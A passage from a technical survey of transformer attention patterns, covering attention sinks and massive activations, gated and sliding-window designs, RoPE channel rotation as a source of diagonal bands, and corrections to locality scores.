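Rizwan and colleagues tested what creates the sink by training two versions of a small eight-layer model to find a value hidden in a text. One version was trained to predict the next token at every position, and the other only to give the answer at the end. In texts of 96 tokens, the first version gave 31.6% of its attention to the first token and the second gave 4.9%. Uniform attention under a causal mask would give about 4.4%, so the second version had practically no sink. Both versions found the answer about equally often. The size of the effect is uncertain because three training runs of the first version ranged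 from 8.9% to 45.5%, but all three were above every run of the second. The result fits the idea that sinks form when heads have to process many positions where they have nothing relevant to attend to.

Softmax may not be the only cause of concentration on the first token. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar concentration in Mamba, which has no softmax attention. Researchers instead calculate an attention-like map from the model's internal updates. The concentration grew with depth and was strongest in the final layers.

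### Massive activations and the origin of the sink

A sink needs a large advantage in score. If the other 999 tokens of a 1,000-token text all have the same score, the first token's score has to be about 7.3 higher to get 60% of the weight. It also has to stay that high whatever the text contains. Most explanations of this advantage involve massive activations, which are values in the residual stream that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. They occur at only a few tokens, and always in the same few entries of the vector.

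*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the process in Llama and Qwen models. Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers change it in the same way in every text. This moves its vector towards a direction that one or two early feed-forward parts amplify. The residual stream carries the resulting huge entries, or massive activations, through the middle layers, and a few attention or feed-forward parts near the end cancel them. In the seven models tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations in first position, but the same tokens rarely did so later in a text. Full stops and line breaks are exceptions, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves, much like a first token.

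Normalisation then rescales each vector to a standard length before it reaches an attention head. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, one of them 3,000 and the rest about 1 in size. Normalisation shrinks the large entry to 64 and the others to about 0.02, whereas the entries of an ordinary token stay near 1. This removes almost everything specific to the token, so any token with massive activations ends up with nearly the same vector and therefore nearly the same key. A head can learn queries that match that key in any text.

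Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, showed that a token becomes a sink if it can attend only to itself. Later tokens average many value vectors, which evens out their differences, whereas the first token has only its own value vector, so its result stays unusually variable. In Llama-2-7B, a few feed-forward neurons in layer 1, counting from 0, respond strongly to such a vector, and the sink appears in layer 2. When Li and colleagues stopped the token at index 10 from attending to any earlier token, it became a new sink. Amplifying the variation in that token's vector had the same effect. Making the vector longer did not, so length alone does not explain the sink.

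GPT-2 produces its attention sink by a different mechanism. It adds a learned vector for each position to the token vectors, and a fixed learned vector, the query bias, to every query. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that the first feed-forward part turns the first token's position vector into massive activations, which produce a key closely aligned with the query bias. Every query therefore gives the first token a higher score. In the layers they measured, the first token received 56% of the attention. This fell to 2% when they gave that token the position vector of the second token, and to 25% when they removed the query biases. Blanking out the token itself had no effect. Many other models have sinks without a query bias or position vectors of this kind, and Ran-Milo and colleagues rightly conclude that no single mechanism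 explains all sinks.

The timing of massive activations and attention sinks also differs between models. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found that the largest jump in massive activations came two layers before the largest jump in the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that massive activations emerge in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B and sinks in the next layer. But Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, report a Qwen3 case where the sink sometimes came first. Activations jumped at layer 6 for all 50 prompts, but the sink formed at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for the other 40.

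Massive activations are a common way for models to build a sink, but training experiments show that models can learn others. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and measured the sink ratio, which is the share of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds a threshold. The standard model had a sink ratio of 46.0% and a largest activation of 3,818. With extra normalisation after each part of a layer, the largest activation fell to 520, but the sink ratio was almost unchanged at 44.7%. Replacing normalisation with a function that limits each entry separately reduced the largest activation to 153 and raised the sink ratio to 61.0%.

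Sun and colleagues also found that heads with a sink gave most of their other attention to nearby tokens. When they computed the training loss only on predictions made after at least 1,024 tokens of context, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 13.0%, and with at least 2,048 tokens it fell to 1.2%. They conclude that the sink helps a head ignore distant text when nearby text is enough for the prediction. If so, a single local head often produces both a stripe at the first token and a band along the diagonal, and a measure of its locality has to treat the two separately.

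### Correcting a locality score

Suppose that the last query in a 1,000-token text gives 60% of its weight to token 1, 30% evenly to the ten tokens before it, and 10% evenly to the rest. The first token is 999 positions away, the ten neighbours are 5.5 positions away on average, and the remaining tokens are about 504 away. The mean distance is

0.6 × 999 + 0.3 × 5.5 + 0.1 × 504 ≈ 651 tokens

Uniform attention would give a mean distance of about 500 tokens, so this head looks less local than a head with no preference. To correct for the sink, the inspector removes token 1 and divides the other weights by 0.4 so that they add up to 1. The mean distance falls to about 130 tokens, and the ten neighbours now have 75% of the weight.

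The corrected figures can mislead as well. The table compares this head with two others that divide their remaining weight in the same proportions, and with uniform attention:

| Weight on token 1 | Mean distance | Weight on ten neighbours | Mean distance without token 1 | Weight on ten neighbours without token 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 130 | 75% | 130 | 75% |
| 60% | 651 | 30% | 130 | 75% |
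| 99% | 990 | 0.75% | 130 | 75% |
| 0.1% (uniform) | 500 | 1% | 499 | 1% |

After correction, the first three heads have the same score, although one of them gives less than 1% of its weight to its neighbours and may do almost nothing at this position. The corrected score shows only which tokens a head prefers when it attends to anything other than the first token. The uncorrected score is very sensitive to the first token: in a text of this length, moving 5% of the weight there from neighbouring tokens adds about 50 tokens to the mean distance. Readers therefore need both scores whenever the first token gets clearly more than uniform attention would give it. The most useful report gives the corrected score and the first token's share, because readers can calculate the uncorrected score from these.

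The local share for a whole map also depends on how the inspector combines the rows. Suppose that one row gives all its weight to neighbours, while another gives 99% to the first token and spreads the last 1% so thinly that almost none of it falls on neighbours. If the inspector excludes the first token, rescales each row and then averages, the local share is about 50%, because both rows count equally. If the inspector instead divides the total local weight by the total remaining weight, the local share is about 99%. The second method is usually better for describing what the head attends to, because it weights each row by its attention to tokens other than the first.

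Sinks also occur at full stops and line breaks, so removing only the first column may not be enough. Column averages show these other sinks if they leave out the earliest queries, which can attend to only a few tokens. Yang and Song average over queries from index 16 onwards and count a head as having a sink if the first token gets more than 30% of the attention. They take the sink to begin at the first layer where at least half of the heads have one. Ran-Milo and colleagues use only the second half of each text. Anyone who removes more columns should list them, because a stripe at a full stop might also be part of a pattern that follows sentences.

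Text length also affects the sink's share. In Rizwan and colleagues' small model, the first token's share fell from 31.6% at 96 tokens to 12.6% at 768. They argue that the sink grew relative to an even share (1 divided by the number of tokens), from 30 times that share to 97 times. That baseline is correct for the last row but too low for an average over all rows, because early queries divide their attention among fewer tokens. Uniform attention would average 4.4% on the first token at 96 tokens and 0.8% at 768. With these baselines, the ratio rises from about 7 to about 16, a much smaller increase that still supports their conclusion.

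### Sink and diagonal as two ways to stop tokens exchanging information

A head can also avoid reading other tokens by attending only to the query's own token, which puts all its weight on the main diagonal. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) compares this with attending to a sink. Both stop information from moving between positions, but a head that attends to a sink with a zero value vector writes nothing, while one that attends to its own token still writes a transformed copy of that token, much as a feed-forward layer would.

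Models benefit from blocking this exchange because attention averages vectors, and repeated averaging makes all the tokens' vectors more alike, an effect called oversmoothing. Súkeník and colleagues show that other parts of a transformer could counteract it, since the residual stream preserves each token's own vector and the value matrix can push vectors apart, but they rarely do so in trained models. When the researchers replaced the learned attention maps of Llama 3 8B with uniform attention, the tokens' vectors became considerably more similar.

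They then prove that, under certain conditions, a head can produce an output of exactly zero only by attending fully to the first token. The proof assumes that the first token has a zero value vector and that the head must copy other tokens in some contexts. It then has to exclude two alternatives:

- **A token could attend to itself and have a zero value vector.** This fails if the value matrix preserves all the differences between the token vectors, as it must when later tokens need to copy any of them. Only a zero vector would then have a zero value.
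- **A token could attend to several tokens whose value vectors cancel out.** This fails if the token vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. It also fails if they all lie on one side of a plane through the origin. Every vector then has a positive component in some common direction, so a weighted average with positive weights has one too and can't be zero.

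Súkeník and colleagues checked the second condition in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 7B. In the middle layers, the vectors of all the other tokens pointed away from the first token's vector, so they did all lie on one side. The theorem concerns an output of exactly zero in an idealised model with the lowest possible loss. In a real head, a very small output may be enough, and there are more ways to produce one.

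If a head doesn't need a zero output, having each token attend to itself would also work. Súkeník and colleagues argue that sinks are more common because learning them incurs a smaller weight penalty. Training usually penalises large weights, and for the combined query and key matrix this penalty amounts to the sum of its singular values. These measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in each independent direction. In the simplest case, the text has a first token and T others, and all T + 1 vectors are at right angles to each other. Let κ be the score advantage that the chosen token needs.

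For a sink, every query follows the same rule, so the matrix needs a single direction, with a singular value of κ√(T + 1). For the diagonal, each query has to match its own key and no other, which takes T + 1 separate directions with a singular value of κ each. The costs are therefore

sink: κ√(T + 1)  diagonal: κ(T + 1)

For a 1,000-token text, the cost is about 32κ for the sink and 1,000κ for the diagonal. Real token vectors overlap, so the actual difference depends on the data. The sink also has an added cost when the copy that a diagonal head writes is useful, because the model then has to produce that copy in the feed-forward part. Súkeník and colleagues included these costs in a proof for a task in which some tokens have to add their predecessor's vector to their own and others have to double their own. They also trained single layers on this task. Beyond 100 tokens, the diagonal solution's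 cost grew almost in proportion to the text's length, while the sink's hardly grew. They haven't yet extended the full proof to RoPE, which most current models use.

Súkeník and colleagues found that 6% of the heads in GPT-2 medium, 0.6% in Llama 3.1-8B and 9.5% in Gemma 7B put at least 40% of their attention weight on the main diagonal. The Llama figure is only about six heads, but they make up more than a tenth of the heads without a sink, so at least 94% of Llama's heads had one. Those sinks may partly explain the low count. A head that puts 62% of its weight on the first token and 38% on the current token falls below the cutoff, even though all its weight outside the sink is on the diagonal.

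A head that attends only to its own token has a mean attention distance of 0 and all its weight within any window, so it scores as perfectly local even though it takes nothing from neighbouring tokens. Reports of local attention should therefore give the share of attention on the query's own token separately from the share on its neighbours.

### Whether the sink carries information

Researchers disagree about whether the sink is idle. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) summarises the case that it is. Gu and colleagues found that the sink has a small value vector and contributes little to the head's output. Barbero and colleagues argue that this makes some heads nearly inactive, which slows the mixing of tokens in deep models. Sok and colleagues found that switching off heads with strong sinks hardly changed a model's accuracy, which supports the same view.

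Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, argue that the sink actively suppresses what other tokens add to the output. They measure a token's contribution by multiplying its attention weight by the relative length of its value vector and by how closely the vector's direction matches that of the total output. Contributions add up to 1 but can be negative. If the other tokens together add 1.0 in some direction and the sink adds −0.3, the output is 0.7, and the sink's contribution is −0.3/0.7, or about −0.43. In the models they studied, the sink's value vector tended to point against those of the other tokens, which they say cancels the accumulated effect of many small weights on irrelevant tokens. They also left sinks out of their main deletion tests because setting the sinks' value vectors to zero distorted the results, which suggests that those vectors are not negligible.

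The two sides are partly answering different questions, because a sink can affect the output without carrying any information about the text. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) point out in *BOS Summary* that a start token under a causal mask attends only to itself, so later tokens get no information about the input from it. A given head reads the same value vector there in every text, and only the amount of attention varies. In models without a start token, an ordinary word comes first, but little information about that word remains. Shi and colleagues found that in Qwen3-4B the first token's vector pointed in nearly the same direction for different inputs once massive activations had formed. The evidence therefore suggests that the first token of a causal language model makes a nearly constant contribution, which is small in many heads but not always negligible.

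Zhu and colleagues also let the first token attend to the whole prompt in one layer, so that it would carry information that later tokens could use. This weakened the sink, and more attention went to informative tokens. In four models that process images and text, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points over step-by-step prompting alone. Later tokens can evidently use information stored at the first position, but an unmodified model doesn't store any there.

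Sinks can have a different role in models without a causal mask. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) studied vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches that can all attend to each other. It found two kinds of sink that look the same in an attention map. Some, mostly in early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, and setting these vectors to zero changed little. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and wrote nearly the same vector to every patch. Setting their value vectors to zero changed the model's later representations considerably, but replacing them with the corresponding vectors from another image had much less effect. These sinks therefore mainly passed on something common to all images.

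### Gated attention and other newer designs

If sinks exist because a head can't turn off its output, adding a way to do so should remove them. Gated attention multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which the model calculates from the current token. Rizwan and colleagues report results that Zihan Qiu and colleagues published in 2025 for a 15-billion-parameter model. Gating reduced the average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to about 94. When all heads shared the same gate, the first token still received 30.1% of the attention.

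Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in their models. A separate gate for each head reduced the sink ratio from 46.0% to 6.4%, and one for each entry of the output reduced it to 4.5%, with little change in perplexity. With a single gate for all heads, the ratio was 31.2%, and with gates that ignored the input it stayed between 41% and 45%. A large reduction therefore requires each head to have its own gate that responds to the current context. Qiu and colleagues' starting figure of 46.7% is a share of attention, while Sun and colleagues' 46.0% is a share of heads, so their similarity is a coincidence.

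Rizwan and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect in models with about a million parameters. Gating lowered the first token's share of attention from 31.6% to 26.1%, a drop much smaller than the variation between training runs. After brief training, their gates still averaged 0.69, compared with 0.12 in the large model, so the heads had not learned to close them. A model with gates can therefore still have sinks in its attention maps.

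Other designs have had mixed results. Li and colleagues trained a model with sigmoid attention, which scores each token separately and doesn't force the weights to add up to 1, and found much weaker sinks. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models give each head a learned sink, an extra score that is included in the softmax but belongs to no token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a test in which the learned sink took much of the weight in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. MiniMax left the learned sink out of the final design. In Fesser and colleagues' vision models, gating removed the sinks with near-zero value vectors but increased the other kind from 0.09 to 3.80 per image.

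These differences make it unsafe to compare raw maps across models. If the earlier head with 60% of its weight on the first token has a zero value vector there, its output is exactly 0.4 times what it would be with that token removed and the other weights rescaled. A gated head with the rescaled map and a gate of 0.4 would produce the same output. In the raw maps, however, the gated head has 75% of its weight on its ten neighbours, while the ungated head has 30%. A comparison should therefore show the ungated model's corrected map and sink share beside the gated model's map and gate values. The gate values are needed because a gated head with a clear local band in its map may still output almost nothing.

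Attention maps may also cover different parts of different models. In Kimi K3, which has a one-million-token context, 69 of the 93 layers use linear attention, which stores earlier text in a fixed-size summary. Only the other 24 layers, which have gates, produce ordinary attention maps. Rizwan and colleagues note that its developers published benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks. In models with a learned sink, the weights on actual tokens add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the sink's share. An inspector should record that share before rescaling the rows, just as with attention to the first token.

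## Finding out why a head attends to nearby tokens

A band along the diagonal can come from the model's design, from a learned preference for a certain distance, or from nearby tokens whose content happens to match the query. The design is the first thing to check, because a band that the design forces is not evidence of what the model learned, and you can usually rule this out or confirm it within a minute by reading the model's configuration file.

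### Patterns that the design forces

In a sliding-window layer, a token can attend only to itself and a fixed number of tokens before it. Many current open models mix these layers with full-attention layers, because a window layer's memory use stops growing once the text is longer than the window. Google's Gemma 4 models have five window layers for every full one, or four in the smallest model, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The 31-billion-parameter version has 50 layers with a 1,024-token window and 10 full layers, according to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models alternate between full layers and layers with a 128-token window, a design that *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) extends to a larger model. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and search, 27 of the 32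 layers have a 128-token window.

Configuration files often list the type of every layer. For example, one on Hugging Face for a small model of the Gemma 4 type labels layers "sliding_attention" or "full_attention" and gives the window as 512 tokens. ZGCM-1 has full-attention layers at 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30, counting from 1. Most software counts from 0, so someone who opens "layer 30" will see a sliding-window layer instead.

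The sketch shows which tokens each of eight query tokens can attend to under four designs. A hash marks a permitted pair.

```
window of 3   fixed blocks   shifted blocks   chosen blocks
#.......      #.......       #.......         #.......
##......      ##......       ##......         ##......
###.....      ###.....       ..#.....         ###.....
.###....      ####....       ..##....         ####....
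..###...      ....#...       ..###...         ##..#...
...###..      ....##..       ..####..         ##..##..
....###.      ....###.       ......#.         ..##..#.
.....###      ....####       ......##         ##....##
```

A sliding window produces a band with a straight lower edge, but only on texts longer than the window. On a 500-token text, a layer with a 1,024-token window looks like a full-attention layer. On texts longer than the window, any stripe at the first token stops at the row where that token leaves the window.

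The fixed and shifted blocks come from *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026), an experimental design that chooses the order of its layers as it runs. It divides the text into windows of equal length and lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens in its own window. In the example, the windows are four tokens long, and their boundaries shift by two tokens from one layer to the next so that information can pass between windows. The resulting triangles in the attention map stay in the same places when the text changes, so comparing several texts can distinguish them from a learned sentence pattern, which could look the same on a single text.

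Some models use block selection, in which a learned scoring step rates groups of keys for each query and the head computes attention only within the highest-scoring groups. The blank areas then move with the text, so a moving edge doesn't prove that the head was free to attend anywhere. The design still leaves blanks that are exactly zero and edges that fall at multiples of the block size, but the choice of blocks reflects what the model learned.

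Attention maps can differ even between related models. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro keeps the linear-attention layers of Kimi K3 but uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention in its other layers. This method selects individual tokens instead of blocks, so its maps have scattered gaps that Kimi K3's maps don't have.

An imposed window also lowers the locality score that uniform attention would get. With a 128-token window, a head with no preference attends at a mean distance of 63.5 tokens. In a 10,000-token text, its locality score is about 0.006, compared with 0.25 in a full-attention layer, so every head in the window layer looks extremely local. A preference within the window can still be informative. Uniform attention would put 6% of the weight on the nearest eight tokens, so a head that puts 60% there has learned to favour them.

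Using attention windows in every layer can make it hard for a model to use distant tokens, even though information can in principle travel further than one window by passing from layer to layer. *INTRA* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B with a 4,096-token window in all 32 layers, which allows a total reach of about 131,000 tokens. After limited retraining, the model scored 1.000 at finding a hidden item in a text of about 4,000 tokens, but 0.111 at about 32,000. In a model that mixes windowed and full-attention layers, the full-attention layers are therefore the natural place to look for long-range attention.

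### How RoPE turns distance into a score

In a full layer, a band has to come from the scores. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of entries, called channels, and turns every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The query and the key both turn, so only the distance between them affects the score. Yang and colleagues write the score of query token t for key token i as a sum of cosines, one for each channel m:

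a(t, i) = Σ ‖q_m‖ ‖k_m‖ cos(φ_m + (i − t) θ_m),  with θ_m = c^(−2m/d)

Here ‖q_m‖ and ‖k_m‖ are the lengths of the query and key within the channel, and φ_m is the angle between them before RoPE rotates them. The content of the two tokens determines these three values. Distance enters only through θ_m, the number of radians the channel rotates per token. θ_m depends on d, the number of entries in a key, and on c, a constant called the base. With d = 128 there are 64 channels, numbered from 0 to 63. If c is 1,000,000, channel 0 completes a turn every 6.3 tokens, and channel 63 takes about 5 million tokens.

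Two channels are enough to build a previous-token head. Suppose every token has the same key and the angles φ make channels 0 and 5 both peak at a distance of one token. If each channel contributes at most 1, the score is 2.00 at distance 1 and 1.48 at distances 0 and 2. At distance 7, channel 0 is almost back at its peak, but channel 5 is negative, so the score is only 0.51. If the queries and keys are long enough to multiply these scores by 5, softmax gives the previous token 13 times the weight of each of its neighbors.

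The example also has a flaw found in real heads. At distance 20, channel 0 has made about three full turns since its peak and channel 5 about one, so the score rises back to 1.97. Even after the scores are multiplied by 5, the previous token gets only 1.14 times the weight of the token 20 positions back, so the map has a second diagonal line almost as strong as the intended one.

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues proved in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) that a RoPE head can put nearly all its attention on the previous token, or on the query's own token, in any text up to a fixed length. A head without position encoding can't do this for every text, because repeated tokens can have identical keys.

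Barbero and colleagues also argue that RoPE does not by itself make attention fade with distance. The common belief that it does rests on a calculation in which all queries and keys are the same constant vector. When they drew queries and keys at random from a normal distribution, the average score was zero at every distance. They also proved that for any query and any distance, there is a key whose score peaks at that distance. RoPE makes a local band possible, but training has to set the lengths and angles of the queries and keys that produce it.

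### Conditions for diagonals, stripes and repeats

In real texts, queries and keys change from token to token. Yang and colleagues treat them as a time series in a framework called TAPPA (Temporal Attention Pattern Predictability Analysis) and derive a condition for each shape:

| Pattern | Condition | Necessary or sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Any regular pattern | Successive queries are similar | Described as necessary, but the proof doesn't establish it |
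| Diagonals | Successive queries are similar, and so are successive keys | Sufficient for nearly even scores along each diagonal |
| Vertical stripes | Successive queries are similar, and one slow channel dominates the score | Sufficient for each key's score to stay steady |
| Repeats every L tokens | Queries and keys repeat every L tokens, and the dominant channel makes a whole number of turns in L tokens | Sufficient for scores to repeat across rows and down columns |

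The claim that regular patterns need similar queries is the weakest of the four. Yang and colleagues prove that when the query changes, at least one score changes by no less than

c₁ ‖q(t+1) − q(t)‖ − c₂

where c₂ is twice the length of the old query times the greatest key length, and c₁ is at most the greatest key length. The result is therefore above zero only if the query changes by more than twice its own length. Two queries of equal length can never differ by that much, even if they point in opposite directions, so for them the inequality guarantees nothing. Yang and colleagues also count repeating patterns as regular although successive queries in them can differ, which contradicts the claim of necessity.

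In their measurements, heads with similar successive queries had more regular maps, while heads with dissimilar ones had scattered maps. The average cosine similarity between successive queries, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was about 0.80 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.86 in Qwen2.5-7B. But heads in the same layer had very similar values, so this measure can't explain why two heads in one layer have different maps.

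The proof of the condition for diagonals is simple and sound. Moving the query and the key one token forward keeps the distance between them the same, so the score changes only if the vectors do. If neither vector changes by more than ε, the score changes by at most ε times the sum of the greatest query and key vector lengths. Scores along each diagonal are therefore nearly even over short stretches, but no diagonal has to stand out from the others. For example, a head whose queries are all zero meets the condition perfectly, yet its attention is uniform.

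The condition isn't necessary either. When a text repeats a passage, matching content can produce a diagonal line even though successive keys differ. "Similar" queries can also differ more than the word suggests, since two queries of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.99 still differ by 14% of that length.

Yang and colleagues tested the effects of RoPE and query similarity on one head with a clear diagonal and a query similarity of 0.99. When they switched RoPE off, the diagonal became rough and broken, and vertical streaks appeared. When they left RoPE on but partly shuffled the queries, the similarity fell to 0.97 and the diagonal remained among scattered bright spots. Some of this head's local attention therefore came from the similarity of neighbouring tokens, and RoPE turned it into a clean line. Because they tested only one head, the result doesn't show how often this happens.

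The slow channel matters for vertical stripes because it barely rotates between one query and the next. If the query also stays similar, each key keeps nearly the same score from row to row. Which key gets a high score depends instead on the angle between the key and the queries, and the first token's special key usually gives it the advantage. In the one head that Yang and colleagues examined for this, a single slow channel carried about 51% of the total channel weight at the sink. Their proof needs the other channels to carry only a small share, but here they carried about 49%, so the example fits the theorem only loosely.

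Repeating patterns are common in lists, tables and code. With a base of 1,000,000, channel 5 turns once every 18.5 tokens, so it makes almost exactly two turns in a record of 37 tokens. If every record has that length and similar content, a query's scores for corresponding tokens are similar across records. The map also repeats along the diagonal for records of any length, because the distance between the query and the key stays the same when both move forward by one record.

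### The spacing of parallel diagonals

Some maps have several parallel diagonals at regular intervals. If one channel dominates the score, the lines recur each time it completes a turn, so the distance between them in tokens is

T = 2π / θ_m = 2πc^(2m/d)

With d = 128 and a base of 1,000,000, the spacing is about 9.7 tokens for channel 2 and 18.5 for channel 5. Lowering the base to 100,000 reduces the spacing for channel 5 to 15.4.

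Yang and colleagues checked the formula on a Qwen2.5 head with a single diagonal, whose key had one very large component in a slow channel. They moved that component to channel 2 and then to channel 5, recomputing the map each time. Both maps had parallel diagonals, which were closer together for channel 2. Lowering the base also narrowed the gaps. The lines faded at long distances, which they attribute to queries and keys becoming less alike. The experiment confirms that a dominant fast channel is enough to produce parallel lines. It can't show that the lines in unaltered maps have this cause, because the researchers moved the component themselves.

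Applying the formula requires knowing how the model numbers its channels. In this section, m counts pairs of entries, starting from 0. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) explains that implementations pair the entries in two ways. Some pair each entry with its neighbour, while Hugging Face's software pairs entry i with entry i + d/2. Yang and colleagues describe the second way in their text, but one of their equations uses the first.

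The same confusion affects the paper's numbers for the original slow channel, which it labels 124 although a head with 128 entries has only 64 channels. Putting m = 124 into the printed formula gives a spacing of 2.65 trillion tokens, but the paper reports 2.4 million. If 124 is an entry number and the second way of pairing applies, the channel is 60 and the spacing is 2.65 million, close to the reported value. No text is long enough for the choice of pairing to matter for this slow channel, but it does matter for fast ones. Entry 5 belongs to channel 5 under one way of pairing and to channel 2 under the other, which changes the predicted spacing from 18.5 tokens to 9.7.

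A model's design can limit the line spacings that a single rotating channel can produce. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) points out that only the fastest quarter of the channels rotate in Gemma 4's full layers. These layers use a base of 1,000,000, so the slowest rotating channel completes a turn in just under 200 tokens. Lines further apart than that in these layers' maps can't come from the period of a single channel.

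In *WavePrune*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) averaged the maps of an unaltered previous-token head in the first layer of Qwen3-8B over 100 texts of 4,096 tokens. A considerable part of the head's attention leaked onto many fainter diagonals, which they call "ghosts". When they ignored each channel's contribution beyond its first full turn, the ghosts disappeared and the previous-token line remained.

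Du and colleagues also proved that if all queries are identical and all keys are identical, no diagonal can dominate in an infinitely long text, because infinitely many others have scores arbitrarily close to its own. The near-tie at distance 20 in the two-channel example is an early case. With more channels, near-ties can be so far apart that a text of normal length contains few of them.

Removing the later turns raised the average score on HELMET, a set of long-text tests, in four of five models (for example, from 35.7 to 40.0 in Qwen3-8B), but lowered it from 38.2 to 35.2 in Llama3.1-8B. Many ghost lines are therefore probably by-products of RoPE, but this can't be assumed for every model, because Llama3.1-8B evidently relied on some of what Du and colleagues removed.

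### Do diagonals need fast channels?

Barbero and colleagues trace diagonals to the fastest channels. They measured the lengths of Gemma 7B's queries and keys within each channel, which limit how much the channel can add to a score. On average, the queries and keys were longest in the slow channels. But two of the 16 heads in the first layer used the fast channels unusually heavily. One attended to the query's own token and the other to the previous token. They found that heavy use of the fastest channels identified such heads very consistently.

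Barbero and colleagues have the better evidence on the origin of sharp diagonal lines. Yang and colleagues reply that diagonals need not depend on fast channels, since their condition doesn't involve speed. But that condition only keeps scores even along each diagonal. For one diagonal to stand out from the next, the score has to change within a token or two, and a slow channel can't do that. In the head that Yang and colleagues altered, the dominant channel turned so slowly that its contribution could change by only about 0.02% over 100 tokens. The original diagonal almost certainly came from weaker, faster channels or from the similar content of neighbouring tokens.

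Fast channels are only part of the explanation. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, examined Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 500 texts of 6,000 tokens. They selected heads that gave at least 10% of their attention, on average, to one fixed distance of up to four tokens. Fast and medium-speed channels determined that distance, and slow ones contributed little. In a toy task where a model had to decide whether a certain token was inside a target window, *AdaRoPE* (2026) found that the useful channels depended on the window's width, so a broad band may well come from slower channels than a thin line does.

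In the heads that Cheng and colleagues selected, the queries or the keys were almost the same for every token before RoPE rotated them. A single direction accounted for more than 90% of the variation, measured from zero, in the queries, the keys, or both. Content therefore had little influence on the scores. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the texts with random tokens, most of these heads kept more than half of their attention on the same distance, and many increased it. They also proved that, in a small attention-only model, nearly constant queries and keys together with suitable RoPE channels are enough for such heads to develop in training.

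Based on these results, one can test any local head by replacing every query with the head's average query and every key with its average key, applying RoPE as usual, and recomputing the map. If the band remains, position alone can produce it, but if it disappears, the band depends on the tokens' content.

Cheng and colleagues also found lines more than 1,000 tokens from the main diagonal, with average weights of about 0.001. That is only a few times the weight of about 0.0004 that uniform attention would give at that distance in their texts.

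Training seems to reduce the influence of some parts of the attention score. In *HiSA*, Borbely, Salzmann and Verscheure (2026) divided queries and keys into parts based on the structure of RoPE. They trained models that leave some of these parts out of each score, using a fixed rule based on the tokens' positions. These models computed only about a third of the query-key products but performed better than models that computed the full score. Models trained with ordinary attention also learned to suppress the same parts.

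Barbero and colleagues saw something similar in Gemma 7B, where queries and keys were short in most of the medium and fast channels. They attribute this to training, which shrinks channels that aren't useful. Ghost lines can still appear, because channels with little influence on average can have a large influence in a single head. Neither finding supports a limit on distance. *ATFlash* (2026) compared giving each channel a cutoff distance suited to its speed with giving all channels the same cutoff. For the same savings in computation, the single cutoff always caused a much larger error. Slow channels therefore carry useful scores for distant tokens, even where fast channels add mostly noise.

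### A cause for the shape is not a use

All of these explanations account for where attention goes, but they explain little about what the model gains from it. Barbero and colleagues could explain how Gemma 7B builds a head that attends only to its own token, but not why. Such a head resembles the residual stream, and they suggest that it might be a training "bug". Súkeník and colleagues' account offers a possible purpose, which is to stop tokens from exchanging information. The RoPE analysis does not depend on whether the head has this purpose.

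Yang and colleagues suggest that layers whose successive queries are similar add less new information and are safer to remove. They combined query similarity with an existing measure to choose nine of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers for removal. Average accuracy on four tests was 59.1%, compared with 53.5% using the existing measure alone. The two selections differed only in that the combined measure removed layer 21 instead of layer 20. The gain is useful for making models smaller, but a single swap is weak evidence that regular attention is dispensable, and it doesn't show what any head in those layers does.

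Barbero and colleagues found a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. Fast channels pick out the previous position, and a slow one probably keeps the head on the start token the rest of the time. In a text with few apostrophes, the head's map looks like a sink with a few stray points near the diagonal. Explaining this shape by the channels alone would show how the head finds the previous token, but not that it responds to apostrophes or what later layers do with the result.

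## Testing whether a block follows the structure of the text

Nearby tokens usually belong to the same sentence or paragraph. A head that attends mostly to nearby tokens, regardless of boundaries, therefore keeps much of its attention within the current sentence or paragraph. Its band can look like a row of blocks, especially on a reduced map with the boundaries drawn in. Showing that a block follows the text requires finding an effect of the boundary beyond the effect of distance.

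### How distance alone can produce a block

Suppose a head gives a token d positions back a weight proportional to e^(−d/100), so the weight falls to 37% of its value every 100 tokens. The head has no information about segments. If a long text comes before the query, the share of attention on the nearest x tokens is

1 − e^(−x/100)

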